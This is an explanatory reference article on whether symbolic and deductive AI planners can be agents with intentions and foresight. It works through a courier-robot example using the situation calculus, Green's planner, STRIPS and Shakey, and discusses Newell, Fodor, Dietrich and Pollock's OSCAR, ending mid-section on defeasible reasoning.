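# Whether symbolic AI can be an agent: intentional states and foresight in deductive systems

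## What the question asks

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence whose programs manipulate explicit, readable representations such as logical sentences, if-then rules and search trees. Some of these programs, called planners, search for a sequence of actions that leads from a described state to a described goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed for decades about whether such a program can be an agent with beliefs, goals and intentions, and whether working out a plan amounts to foresight.

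A courier robot has to fetch a parcel from the next room. Its memory holds statements that an engineer typed in: the robot is in the office, the parcel is in the storeroom, and the door between them is shut. It also holds rules about what each action changes. Opening a shut door makes it open, going through an open door puts the robot on the other side, and gripping a parcel in the same room puts the parcel in the robot's hand. From these statements and rules, the planner proves that four steps (open the door, go through, grip the parcel, come back) will end with the parcel in the office. The robot carries out the steps and the parcel arrives. Did the robot foresee that result, and did it intend it?

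People who answer yes and people who answer no agree on how the system produces its proof. They disagree about what foreseeing and intending are, partly because some of the words they use have more than one meaning.

### Symbolic and deductive systems

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) describes symbolic AI as the explicit processing of symbolic representations with tools from logic. He contrasts it with subsymbolic AI, which runs on a lower-level architecture, such as a neural network, that has no symbolic interpretation of its own. An engineer who inspects a neural network finds numerical weights, whereas the courier robot's memory holds a sentence about a door.

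A deductive system is a narrower kind of symbolic system, one that reaches its conclusions or actions by applying fixed inference rules to stored statements. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a paper about a logic-programming tool for legal decisions, distinguishes deduction, which computes what follows from facts and rules, from induction, which looks for the rules. The courier robot's engineer worked out the rules herself and typed them in. Everything the planner concludes follows from what she typed, although she may never have thought of the four-step plan.

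### Intentionality is not intending

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines the philosophical term "intentionality" as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that mental states can be about things that don't exist. A person can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist. The courier robot has at least the outward form of this feature, because if a colleague takes the parcel home overnight, the sentence in the robot's memory still places it in the storeroom.

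An intentional state is any state with content of this sort, such as a belief, desire, hope, fear or intention. An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides further planning and action. A belief that it is raining is about the weather but involves no such commitment. So a critic may grant that the robot's stored sentences are about the door and still deny that the robot intends to open it. But nothing can intend to open a door without having some state that is about the door.

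The fact that the robot's sentences are about milk doesn't show that it has a mind, because a shopping list is also about milk and has no mind. Philosophers therefore distinguish original intentionality, the meaning that a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, the meaning that it has only because people interpret or use it in some way. The list has derived intentionality. Whether the robot's sentences have original or derived intentionality is one of the main points in dispute.

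The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: the intention to do something later, the intention with which someone does something now, and intentional action itself. The courier robot offers a candidate for each. Before it moves, it has a stored plan to fetch the parcel. While it opens the door, the plan links the opening to the fetching. The fetching itself is the candidate for intentional action.

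In his early work, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that having an intention consists in having a suitable desire and a suitable belief. On that view, a program that stores a goal and a rule for reaching it comes close to having an intention, provided that the goal and the rule count as a desire and a belief. Most philosophers of action now reject that reduction and follow Michael Bratman, who holds that an intention involves a commitment that a strong desire lacks and has a distinct role in long-term planning. On Bratman's account, a program has an intention only if something in it persists, settles what to do and shapes later planning.

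List quotes a 2019 article by Miller on explanation in AI that maps the parts of a classical planner onto everyday psychology. Goals correspond to desires, the model of the environment to beliefs, and the intermediate states on the way to the goal to intentions. On this mapping, the courier robot would intend the state "the door is open". Miller wanted to make machines understandable to the people who use them, and the mapping serves that purpose well. It shows that the parts of a planner can serve as desires, beliefs and intentions in an ordinary explanation of action, but it does not show that "the door is open" is an intention.

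### What makes something an intentional agent

An intentional agent is a system that acts towards goals on the basis of intentional states. List, who uses nearly the same definition, counts any representation of what things are like as a belief, and any representation of a target state, or ranking of such states, as a desire. The courier robot easily meets this standard if a typed-in sentence counts as a representation.

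Other accounts require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory in philosophy treats agency as a functional organisation in which the right mental states cause the right movements in the right way. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who think the system must have internal states that really carry the relevant content. Instrumentalists think it appropriate to ascribe mental states wherever doing so yields successful predictions. Davidson was stricter than either group, because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. The entry also describes philosophers who challenge the standard theory because they think some simple organisms act without representing anything, which would mean that not every agent is an intentional agent.

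Agency may also come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, decline to give a single definition and describe seven dimensions along which systems vary: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning (with self-monitoring), learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva ranks low on most of these. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The courier robot plans a good deal but does not learn. Listing planning and learning separately suggests that a system could have one without the other, although Chai and Railton also regard adjustment to feedback as inherent in agency, which would count against the robot.

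### Symbolic systems that learn, and neural ones that do not

Learning here means a lasting change in a system's rules, concepts or dispositions caused by its experience. Recording a new observation is not enough. When the courier robot's camera detects that the door is now open and the program updates one sentence, the robot has new information but will approach its next errand the same way as before.

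Symbolic systems can learn, though people often assume they cannot. One example is Soar, a general-purpose architecture for intelligent programs that dates from the 1980s. Its know-how consists of if-then rules that propose, evaluate and apply actions. Suppose a courier built on Soar reaches a corridor with two doors and has no rule that favours either. Soar treats this as an impasse and opens a subproblem, in which the program works out where each door leads and chooses the left one. A mechanism called chunking then condenses that reasoning into a new rule. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, the new rule bypasses both the impasse and the reasoning, and Soar does not have to learn it again. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) describes chunking as continuous, so a Soar program learns while it acts. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated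 Interactive Instruction* (2025), a Soar agent uses chunking to acquire the rules for carrying out new verbs.

Some chunks only summarise what the program could have worked out anyway. But *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that the reasoning in a subproblem can include inductive steps as well as deductive ones, and then the new rule goes beyond what the old rules implied. Even a purely deductive chunk is a lasting change in the program's rules, caused by something that happened to the program.

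Inductive logic programming is a plainer case, because its purpose is to find rules that nobody wrote. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a system receives the word "inductive" paired with the letter e, "logic" with c, and "programming" with g. The system also receives definitions of a few basic notions, such as the first item of a list and the remainder after that item is removed. It then searches for rules that fit, and can find two. If nothing remains after the first letter of a word is removed, the answer is that letter. Otherwise, the answer is the same as the answer for the remainder. Together, these rules pick out the last letter of a word of any length. Some systems keep the rules they find and use them on later problems, so the change lasts. People still write the basic definitions, and Cropper and colleagues report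 that most systems able to invent a new concept need much guidance from the user to do it.

Neural networks do not always learn. Training adjusts a network's weights, but once the developers freeze them, they stay the same whatever the network processes. A frozen language model can still use a fact from earlier in a conversation, but only while that text remains in its input, so the fact is more like the robot's updated sentence about the door than like a chunk.

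| | Learns | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | Soar with chunking; inductive logic programming | The courier robot's planner |
| **Neural** | A network still in training | A network with frozen weights |

The right-hand column includes both the courier robot, which has never learned anything, and the frozen network, which learned nearly everything it can do and then stopped learning. Requiring an agent to have learned excludes the robot but not the network, while requiring it to still be able to learn excludes both. Neither requirement excludes a system because it uses symbols.

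### Three things that foresight can mean

"Foresight" covers at least three different things. The division is this reference's own, and other writers draw the lines elsewhere.

In the weakest sense of foresight, a system's behaviour fits the future although nothing in the system represents it. A hibernating animal is ready for winter, apparently without any thought of it. Suppose the courier robot has a rule that sends it to the charger whenever its battery falls to a fifth. The rule prevents a breakdown in the corridor, as the engineer intended, but the robot's memory contains no statement about a breakdown.

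Lookahead means computing consequences from a stored model before acting. The planner does this when it derives, with the door still shut, that the parcel will end up in the office. The machine contains a description of a future state, and that description helps determine what it does. The psychologist Albert Bandura (2018) makes a related point about people in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*. He observes that a future state cannot cause anything now because it does not exist yet, and that the goal and the outcome a person pictures in the present govern behaviour instead.

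Open-world foresight is more demanding. It means anticipating consequences that the modeler did not write down, either outright or by implication. Suppose a cat lives in the storeroom and will get out if the robot opens the door. A person who knew about the cat would probably think of this before opening the door. If the robot's rules contain nothing about cats, it cannot deduce from them that the cat will escape. Deriving the four-step plan is still lookahead, because the plan follows from the engineer's statements, even though she may never have thought of it.

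Much of the argument about planners goes wrong here because one side says planners can look ahead and the other says they lack foresight in an open world, and both can be right.

Older accounts of human action also link intention and foresight. Bandura (2007), in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, lists four core properties of human agency: intentionality, forethought, self-reactiveness (holding oneself to standards) and self-reflectiveness (examining one's own thoughts and actions). By "intentionality" he means forming intentions, not aboutness (a mental state's being about something). His 2018 list drops intentionality as a separate property and puts action plans under forethought. In judging responsibility, criminal courts often ask whether the accused intended or foresaw a harm.

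### Five views

There are five main views on whether the courier robot and systems like it are agents. The first is that a program is an agent if it derives its actions from stored statements and goals by reasoning with symbols. The second, which owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system is an agent if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires explains and predicts its behaviour well. Critics of both reply that a program's symbols mean something only to the people who write and read them, so the program has no beliefs or intentions of its own. A fourth view is that agency requires learning, so a system whose rules all came from its designers is not an agent, however well it plans. The last is that an agent must have a perspective and interests, and that nothing can have goals of its own unless things can go well or badly for it.

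## How a deductive system looks ahead and chooses an action

All five views concern a mechanism that researchers developed between 1959 and 1971. In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that a program should decide what to do by deducing it from statements about its circumstances. A person would state the premises in a formal language, and a reasoning program would draw the conclusions. In McCarthy's example, he is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to go to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive to the airport. In *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues call this the oldest planning problem in AI.

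*Axioms for the airport problem* (1983) restates those premises in a later notation. The first axiom is that the traveller wants to be at the airport, and the next is that he is at his desk. The system stores the want in memory as a sentence, in the same format as the fact about the desk. McCarthy kept this approach for the rest of the century. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) describes an agent that decides what to do by inferring that a course of action is appropriate to its goals.

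### The situation calculus

A program that reasons about change has to handle contradictory statements, such as "the door is closed" and "the door is open", that can each be true at different times. *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (McCarthy, 1963) offered a notation for this, meant for a planned program called the Advice Taker. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) developed the notation into the situation calculus.

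A situation is the complete state of the world at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program stores only some facts about it and labels each one with the situation in which it holds. "The door is closed" becomes "the door is closed in s0", where s0 is the initial situation.

An action turns one situation into another. For any situation s, open(s) is the situation that results from opening the door in s. One rule for this action is that, for every situation s, if the door is closed in s, then it is open in open(s). Such rules let a program state and prove things about situations that have not occurred, which it names by listing the actions that would produce them.

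### Green's planner

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), used this notation to get plans from a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green 1969) gives an example with three axioms: an object is at place b in the starting situation; if the object is at b, pushing it from b to c puts it at c; and if it is at c, pushing it from c to d puts it at d. Green then asks the program whether there is a situation in which the object is at d.

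The program assumes that the object is not at d in any situation and looks for a contradiction. It attaches a blank to this assumption to hold the answer. By the rule for the second push, the object can then never be at c either, since pushing it from c would put it at d. As the program infers this, it writes "push from c to d" into the blank. By the rule for the first push, the object can never be at b, and the program adds "push from b to c" as the earlier action. This contradicts the starting situation, where the object is at b. There must therefore be a situation with the object at d, and the blank now contains the two pushes that lead to it. In this proof the program found the last action first and worked backward, though Green notes that other proof strategies fill in the actions in other orders.

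A plan of this kind can allow for some uncertainty. In another of Green's examples, a machine at a has to reach d. Its only available action takes it to either b or c, and which one isn't known in advance. Reaching d from b takes a different action than reaching it from c. The theorem prover can show that d is reachable, but its answer is that one of two sequences will work, which doesn't tell the machine which to follow. With further axioms about testing where the machine is and choosing accordingly, the answer can be a branching plan in which the machine acts, checks whether it is at b, and chooses its next action based on the result. Green also describes a plan in which the machine goes to a place where a guide lives and asks for the rest of the route. Both plans depend on someone having written the uncertainty into the axioms, as with the axiom that the first action leads to b or c.

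Green's method was slow, mainly because the program had to prove that things stayed the same. Suppose the courier robot opens the door and the plan depends on the parcel still being in the storeroom. The rule for opening doors doesn't mention parcels, so the program needs another axiom, that opening a door leaves parcels where they are, and must use it in the proof. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) says that one of the method's major disadvantages was that the program had to re-establish every unchanged property after each action, including the irrelevant ones. This is part of the frame problem, the problem of representing and working out what an action leaves unchanged and which facts are relevant to it.

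### STRIPS and Shakey

Two of Green's colleagues at SRI found a way round the difficulty that was good enough for a robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe a planner that keeps a list of facts, which they call a world model, and changes the list directly. Each action the planner can consider has three parts:

- its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible;
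- a delete list, the facts that may stop being true;
- an add list, the facts that become true.

To predict what an action would do, the program removes the facts on the action's delete list from its world model, adds those on the add list, and keeps the rest. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that repeatedly proving that facts still hold is tedious, so they specify only what an action affects and assume everything else stays the same. STRIPS still uses a theorem prover, but only within a single world model, for example to check whether an action's preconditions hold or whether the goal is satisfied.

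The assumption is strong. Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) list what it commits the planner to: only one action happens at a time, each action is effectively instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. They call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", but most research on automatic planning built on that solution for many years.

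SRI built STRIPS for a real robot. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the project, which ran from 1966 to 1972 and produced a mobile robot that could plan tasks, find routes and rearrange simple objects. The robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. The team called it Shakey because the camera shook when the cart moved. Its world consisted of rooms, doorways and large boxes that it could push.

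In one test, Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS a description of four rooms along a corridor and the goal of reaching a certain spot in another room. The program returned five steps: go to the first door, go through it into the corridor, go to the fourth door, go through it, and go to the spot. This took about two minutes of computing time, most of it for proofs.

Another test shows that planning is separate from moving. The goal was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach, and STRIPS planned to push a box to the switch, climb on the box and turn on the light. Shakey could not climb boxes or turn on switches, but STRIPS could plan the climb because someone had given it a description of climbing with preconditions and effects. Fikes and Nilsson call this description an operator and distinguish it from the action routine, the program that turns the wheels. STRIPS plans by applying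 operators to world models while the robot stands still.

Some of Fikes and Nilsson's contemporaries asked why anyone would build a program to assemble procedures that a programmer could easily write by hand. The two researchers replied that any set of handwritten procedures is finite, and that a robot needs a way to combine them when a task falls just outside the set.

### The courier robot's errand, written out

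The same format fits the courier robot. The office is room A and the storeroom is room B. The robot starts in room A with an empty hand, the door is closed, and the parcel is in room B. The goal is for the parcel to be in room A. A parcel in the robot's hand does not count as being in a room, so the robot has to put it down in room A.

The engineer has described four kinds of action. X and Y stand for rooms, and the planner fills in A or B.

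| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | door closed; hand empty | door closed | door open; room A is cold |
| Go from X to Y | robot in X; door open | robot in X | robot in Y |
| Pick up the parcel in X | robot in X; parcel in X; hand empty | parcel in X; hand empty | robot holds parcel |
| Put down the parcel in X | robot in X; robot holds parcel | robot holds parcel | parcel in X; hand empty |

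The storeroom has no heating, and the engineer knows that an open door lets the cold into the office. So she put "room A is cold" on the add list for opening the door. The goal of this errand includes no condition on temperature.

The plan has five steps. For each step, the next table lists all the facts that the planner computes for the moment after that step.

| Step | Facts after the step |
|---|---|
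| Start | robot in A; parcel in B; door closed; hand empty |
| 1. Open the door | robot in A; parcel in B; door open; hand empty; room A is cold |
| 2. Go from A to B | robot in B; parcel in B; door open; hand empty; room A is cold |
| 3. Pick up the parcel in B | robot in B; robot holds parcel; door open; room A is cold |
| 4. Go from B to A | robot in A; robot holds parcel; door open; room A is cold |
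| 5. Put down the parcel in A | robot in A; parcel in A; door open; hand empty; room A is cold |

"Room A is cold" enters the list at the first step and stays to the end because no action deletes it. The parcel's position changes at steps 3 and 5 and carries over at the others. Green's format needs a separate axiom for each kind of fact that an action leaves unchanged. With five kinds of fact (where the robot is, where the parcel is, the door, the hand and the temperature) and four kinds of action, there are twenty pairs. The action changes the fact in seven of them, so the engineer would have to write thirteen more axioms.

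### Searching forward and backward

The planner has to find these five steps among the other things the robot could do. A forward search begins with the starting facts and tries every action whose preconditions hold. At the start the robot can only open the door, and after that it can only go to room B. There it can pick up the parcel or go back to room A. Going back produces a list of facts that the planner has already generated, so the planner drops that branch. After picking up the parcel, the robot can put it down again, which also repeats an earlier list, or carry it to room A. In room A it can return to room B, which again repeats an earlier list, or put the parcel down, which satisfies the goal.

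That takes very little work because the robot's world has only seven reachable states. But the number grows quickly with more rooms and parcels. A world with ten rooms, every door open, five parcels and a robot that carries one parcel at a time has 1.5 million reachable states.

A backward search starts from the goal and looks for an action that could achieve it. Only putting the parcel down in room A adds "parcel in A". Before that action, the robot must be in room A with the parcel in its hand. The planner takes these conditions as its new goal and repeats the search. The table below lists the actions in the order the planner finds them, starting with the last step of the errand.

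| Action found | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| Put down the parcel in A | robot in A; robot holds parcel |
| Go from B to A | robot in B; robot holds parcel; door open |
| Pick up the parcel in B | robot in B; parcel in B; hand empty; door open |
| Go from A to B | robot in A; parcel in B; hand empty; door open |
| Open the door | robot in A; parcel in B; hand empty; door closed |

The last row matches the starting facts, so the search ends and the planner reads the steps from bottom to top. This search can reach dead ends too. For example, picking up the parcel in room A would also put it in the robot's hand, but the parcel would have to be in room A already.

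"Room A is cold" is not in this table. A backward search covers only the goal and the conditions required by the steps towards it, and none of these involves the temperature. The planner produces the sentence only if it also runs the plan forward to compute the states in between.

STRIPS works both backward from the goal and forward from the current state. It tries to prove the goal from the current facts, and when the proof fails, it looks for an action that would supply what is missing. In the courier example, that action is putting the parcel down in room A. The robot is already in room A but is not holding the parcel, so it must first pick it up, which requires being in room B, which requires an open door. The robot can open the door immediately, so STRIPS applies that action to the world model, then the move to room B, then the pick-up. When STRIPS returns to the step of putting the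 parcel down, the robot in the model is in room B, so it adds the walk back to room A. Because STRIPS applies each action forward as soon as it can, its world models do contain "room A is cold".

### What a heuristic does

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that estimates how promising a state is, so the planner can try the most promising states first. A simple heuristic for the courier counts the steps that would remain if every door were already open. At the start the count is four: go, pick up, come back, put down. This is one too few, because the door is closed, but the estimate is still useful. When the robot in the model is in room B beside the parcel, going back to room A would raise the count from three to four, while picking up the parcel would lower it to two. The planner therefore tries the pick-up first and never explores going back without the parcel.

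STRIPS used a cruder estimate, based on factors such as the number of goals remaining and the complexity of the missing part of the proof. This usually led directly to a plan, but the plan was not always sensible. In the light-switch test, STRIPS had the robot climb onto the box and off again before pushing it. The plan would have worked, but Fikes and Nilsson call it "interesting but non-optimal".

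The Shakey project also produced A*, a search method that adds the cost of the steps so far to the estimated cost of the remaining steps and tries the option with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a lowest-cost plan. The courier's estimate is never too high, since a closed door can only add steps.

The heuristic affects the order in which the planner considers possibilities and sometimes which plan it chooses. It does not change what the actions do in the model, so a bad heuristic can slow the courier down or send it on a detour, but it cannot let the courier through a closed door.

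### Sensing, acting and replanning

The planning described so far happens in the planner's memory, but a real robot has to carry out the plan in a world that may not match the model. Green knew this from the SRI robot, which had no arm and moved things by pushing them with a bumper. Objects slipped and the floor was uneven. One of his axioms assumed that only the object being pushed would move, although it might well hit another object. He proposed that the robot plan a push, carry it out, back up, look at where the object had ended up, and plan again from there. He pointed out that a robot that keeps checking can use simpler and less accurate axioms, and that simpler axioms can lead to shorter proofs.

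STRIPS came with a separate program to check progress during the errand. As Fikes and Nilsson explain in their retrospective, the actual state after a step rarely matches the predicted one exactly, and most of the differences are harmless. The program therefore works out, for each point in the plan, which facts must hold for the remaining steps to work. For the courier, these are the conditions in the backward-search table. Once the robot is back in room A with the parcel, it doesn't matter if someone shuts the door behind it, because the only step left does not depend on the door.

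After each step, the program checks whether the goal is already true, then whether the conditions for the plan's last step hold, then those for the step before it, and so on. If a colleague has meanwhile left the parcel in room A, the robot stops. If the robot drops the parcel in room B, the conditions for picking it up hold again, and the robot picks it up without making a new plan.

Now suppose a draught shuts the door while the robot is in room B with the parcel in its hand. The camera detects the closed door, and the program replaces "door open" with "door closed". None of the steps in the plan has all its conditions met, so the planner has to start again from the new facts. The robot cannot leave through a closed door, and it cannot open the door without an empty hand. The only action available is to put the parcel down, so the new plan is to do that, open the door, pick the parcel up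 again, go to room A and put it down there.

A person with full hands does the same at a closed door. The manoeuvre follows from the precondition the engineer attached to opening the door and the new fact about the door; she never wrote a rule for this case. The robot has learned nothing, since its four action descriptions are the same as before the draught.

In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson suggested that STRIPS could turn its solutions into new operators by replacing the particular objects with variables. The Shakey team later built programs that generalised and learned such combined actions. A courier with this ability could store "put down, open, pick up" as a single action and use it on later errands.

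How well the planner predicts depends on modelling choices, such as how the engineer describes the draught. After the door closes, room A may warm up again, but "room A is cold" stays in memory because she described no action or sensor reading that removes it. She could instead have written a rule that room A is cold whenever the door is open. STRIPS tracks which basic facts each derived fact depends on, so it would have stopped relying on "room A is cold" once the fact that the door is open was removed.

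### What the system stores, what it computes and what its author supplied

Before it plans, the courier robot stores a list of current facts, four action descriptions and a goal. After planning, it also stores the plan and the conditions that each step needs. The goal is a sentence, "parcel in A", that the program tries to make true. The robot stores no reason for wanting the parcel there and has no way to weigh this goal against another, such as a warm office. The BDI architecture, an agent design with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, keeps an adopted plan in the intentions store. The courier just has a current plan, which it follows until the goal is true or the checks fail.

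The system computes which actions are possible, what the facts would be after each one, which sequence of actions reaches the goal, and whether that sequence is still on course to reach it. Given the same facts, goal and program, the planner finds the same plan every time, assuming it makes no random choices.

The engineer supplied the action descriptions, the search procedure, the heuristic and the vocabulary. The vocabulary limits both what the robot can register and what it can predict. The robot gets new facts from its camera, but it can store them only as sentences the engineer provided, such as "door open" and "door closed". It has no sentence for a cat sitting in the doorway. The engineer, or whoever wanted the parcel, also gave the robot its goal.

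She did not supply the five-step plan, the list of facts after each step, or the idea of putting the parcel down to open the door. She also did not specify that the robot should open the door in order to fetch the parcel. The planner derived that connection from the fact that going to room B requires an open door. It computes both "door open" and "room A is cold" from the same add list, but only "door open" is a condition for a later step.

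## The view that reasoning with symbols is enough

On the first of the five views, the courier robot believes that the door is closed and wants the parcel to be in the office, in the ordinary sense of both words. "Door closed" is a state inside the machine that is about the door and helps cause what the robot does next. "Parcel in A" is a state that the robot acts to make true. Supporters of the view think that a state is a belief or a desire because it plays such a part in reasoning and action. They don't think it matters whether the state is in a brain or a chip, or whether the system learned it or an engineer typed it in.

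### Physical symbol systems

The AI researchers Newell and Simon (1975) set out the theory of symbols behind this view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols joined together. It also contains processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. By their definition, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out.

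By these definitions, "door closed" designates the door. When the camera detects a closed door, the sentence enters the robot's memory and the planner makes opening the door the first step, so the robot's behaviour depends on the door. "Open the door" designates a process, which the robot carries out when it reaches that step. Unlike a shopping list, the robot's sentences affect behaviour without anybody reading them, which is the main reason for thinking that they are more than a list.

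Newell and Simon's hypothesis has two parts. The necessity claim is that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. Newell and Simon compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, another short, general claim that guides what scientists look for and that only evidence can support or refute.

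The claim of necessity looks weaker now than it did in 1975, because the most capable AI systems are neural networks that nobody assembled from readable expressions. A defender can reply that analysis may yet find symbols inside them. Only the claim of sufficiency matters for the courier, and even that does not apply directly, because a full physical symbol system can create any expression and modify it in any way, whereas the courier's planner has a fixed vocabulary and four action descriptions. The part of the theory that is useful for the courier is its account of designation, which is supposed to explain how marks in a machine can be about a door.

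### The knowledge level

Engineers can describe one computer as circuits, as logical operations or as a program that manipulates symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposes a further level above the program. At this level the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge, and a single law, the principle of rationality, governs what it does. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. This knowledge need not be true, so it is closer to what philosophers call belief.

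When the draught shuts the door on the courier robot in room B, an observer can predict that it will put the parcel down if she knows its goal and what opening a door requires. She doesn't need to know how the planner searches.

The same style of description explains failures. When programmers say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, Newell takes them to mean that the program could not find the right move however much it processed what it already contains. Similarly, the courier lets the cat out of the storeroom because it doesn't know about the cat, and a faster processor would not help.

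On Newell's account, an agent that has a set of logical sentences knows everything that follows from them. In that sense, the courier knows the five-step plan as soon as the engineer has typed in the facts and action descriptions, and the search only gives it access to what it already knows. No person knows all the consequences of what they believe, and Newell accepts that the knowledge level is only an approximation. For example, it would not have predicted the needless climb in STRIPS's plan for the light switch, which one can explain only by looking at the search.

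Conflicting goals cause a deeper failure. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he would marry. The princess's knowledge and goals, even if fully described, do not determine which door she chooses.

Newell holds that the levels exist and are not just ways of looking at a machine, because an arbitrary electronic circuit has no description at the logic level. Whether a system has a given level is therefore a fact about that system. Here he differs from Dennett, whose intentional stance leaves the ascription of beliefs to the observer. But Newell also writes that the agent behaves as if it had the knowledge, and that what it really has is a symbol system. So whether the courier literally has beliefs depends on what its symbols are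 and do, and predicting its behavior successfully does not settle the question.

### How a mechanism can respect meaning

An old objection to thinking machines is that they respond to the shapes of symbols, but thinking requires responding to what the symbols mean. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Haugeland developed the best-known answer, which relies on modern formal logic. According to Newell and Simon, logicians made progress by treating proof as a game with meaningless tokens and purely syntactic rules. But the logicians chose rules that never lead from true sentences to a false one.

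Suppose the courier's engineer has typed in the sentence "if the door is open, room A is cold", and the camera has added "the door is open". The program has a rule of inference that adds Q whenever its memory contains both "if P, Q" and P. It compares the words between "if" and the comma with the second sentence, character by character. They match, so it adds the remaining words, "room A is cold", to memory as a new sentence. It would add "M3" in the same way if given "if K7, M3" and "K7". The program never uses the meaning of "cold", yet if the two original sentences are true, the new one must be true too.

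A rule that adds P wherever memory contains "if P, Q" and Q would be just as mechanical but much less useful. On a day when the heating has failed, it would lead the robot from the true sentence "room A is cold" to the false sentence "the door is open".

With the right rules, a chain of physical causes can match a chain of reasons. The processor adds "room A is cold" because certain patterns matched, and a person who understood the sentences would draw the same conclusion. Fodor thought that human minds work this way too, with beliefs and desires stored as sentences in an inner language. If he was right, a critic cannot dismiss the courier for only manipulating shapes, because brains would be doing that as well.

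In *Computationalism*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich (1990) gives an example that helps distinguish reasoning from storing answers. One device calculates four times seven by adding four sevens, and another looks up 28 in a stored table. Dietrich argues that only the first really multiplies, because somebody had to work out the products in the table beforehand. The planner resembles the first device because it works out plans that nobody put into it, whereas a courier with a stored script for every errand would resemble the second.

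Dietrich also argues that if thinking is computation, both people and computers have states that are about things, but neither makes decisions in the ordinary sense of wilfully selecting among alternatives. Few supporters of the view would welcome this conclusion. Apart from random events, the procedure and its starting state fix what happens next. On this argument, the complaint that the courier only executes its program would apply equally to the engineer. However, Dietrich expects cognitive science to abandon the idea that all thinking is inference over sentences, and he thinks the relevant computations might turn out to be, for example, operations on vectors.

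### Pollock's OSCAR

Deduction by itself is a poor model of how people form beliefs. The philosopher John Pollock, in *OSCAR*, points out that a person can sensibly decide to adopt a kitten while knowing almost nothing about most of the kittens in the world. The person relies on conclusions that the evidence makes probable but does not guarantee. Pollock designed OSCAR, an agent that reasons this way, and implemented it as a program.

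OSCAR reasons defeasibly, drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If a reliable colleague says it isn't, that is a reason for the opposite conclusion, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Learning that the object is under red light provides an undercutting defeater. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

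When the reasons for and against a belief are equally strong, the agent should withhold it. Pollock applies this to a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. There is an excellent reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But if all the others lose, this one wins, so the reasons to believe that the others will lose combine into a reason against believing that this one will lose. The conclusions all defeat one another, so the agent may believe that any particular ticket is very unlikely to win, but not that it will lose.

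Pollock believed that a machine with the right architecture of this kind would be a person. His 1989 book *How to Build a Person* describes a person as "a thing that literally thinks, feels, and is conscious". According to *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993), a critical notice of the book, its central thesis is that building a person amounts to building a physical system that adequately models human rationality, and that this is essentially a computational task. Pollock bases this on a form of functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its role in the whole system. The notice adds that semantics, on his account, plays no role in the computations of rational thought, which agrees with the argument from form to meaning.

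The argument is much stronger for thinking than for feeling. According to the notice, Pollock himself had denied in 1987 that a description of roles could capture the qualities of experience, because they all play the same kind of role in reasoning. The look of red supports beliefs about red things just as the look of green does for green things. The notice's criticism is that the book doesn't explain why this objection no longer holds. A system may be able to have beliefs and intentions even if the objection does hold, but a system with only those would fall short of Pollock's description of a person.

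The program also fell well short of the design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* describes its defeasible reasoning as sophisticated, but at the level of elementary logic. It reports finding no work with OSCAR on the operators logicians use for sentences such as "the colleague believes that the door is open". So OSCAR shows that a program can weigh reasons, but Pollock's claim that a complete version would think remains untested.

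### Withdrawing a conclusion without learning

Suppose the courier reasons as OSCAR does. Its camera image shows an open door, so it concludes that the door is open and that room A is cold. Then it reads in the maintenance log that the camera froze an hour ago. Later a technician messages the courier that the log entry was about another robot's camera.

| Statement | After the image | After the log entry | After the message |
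|---|---|---|---|
| The image shows an open door | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| The image is out of date | no reason for it | accepted | withdrawn |
| The door is open | accepted | withdrawn | accepted |
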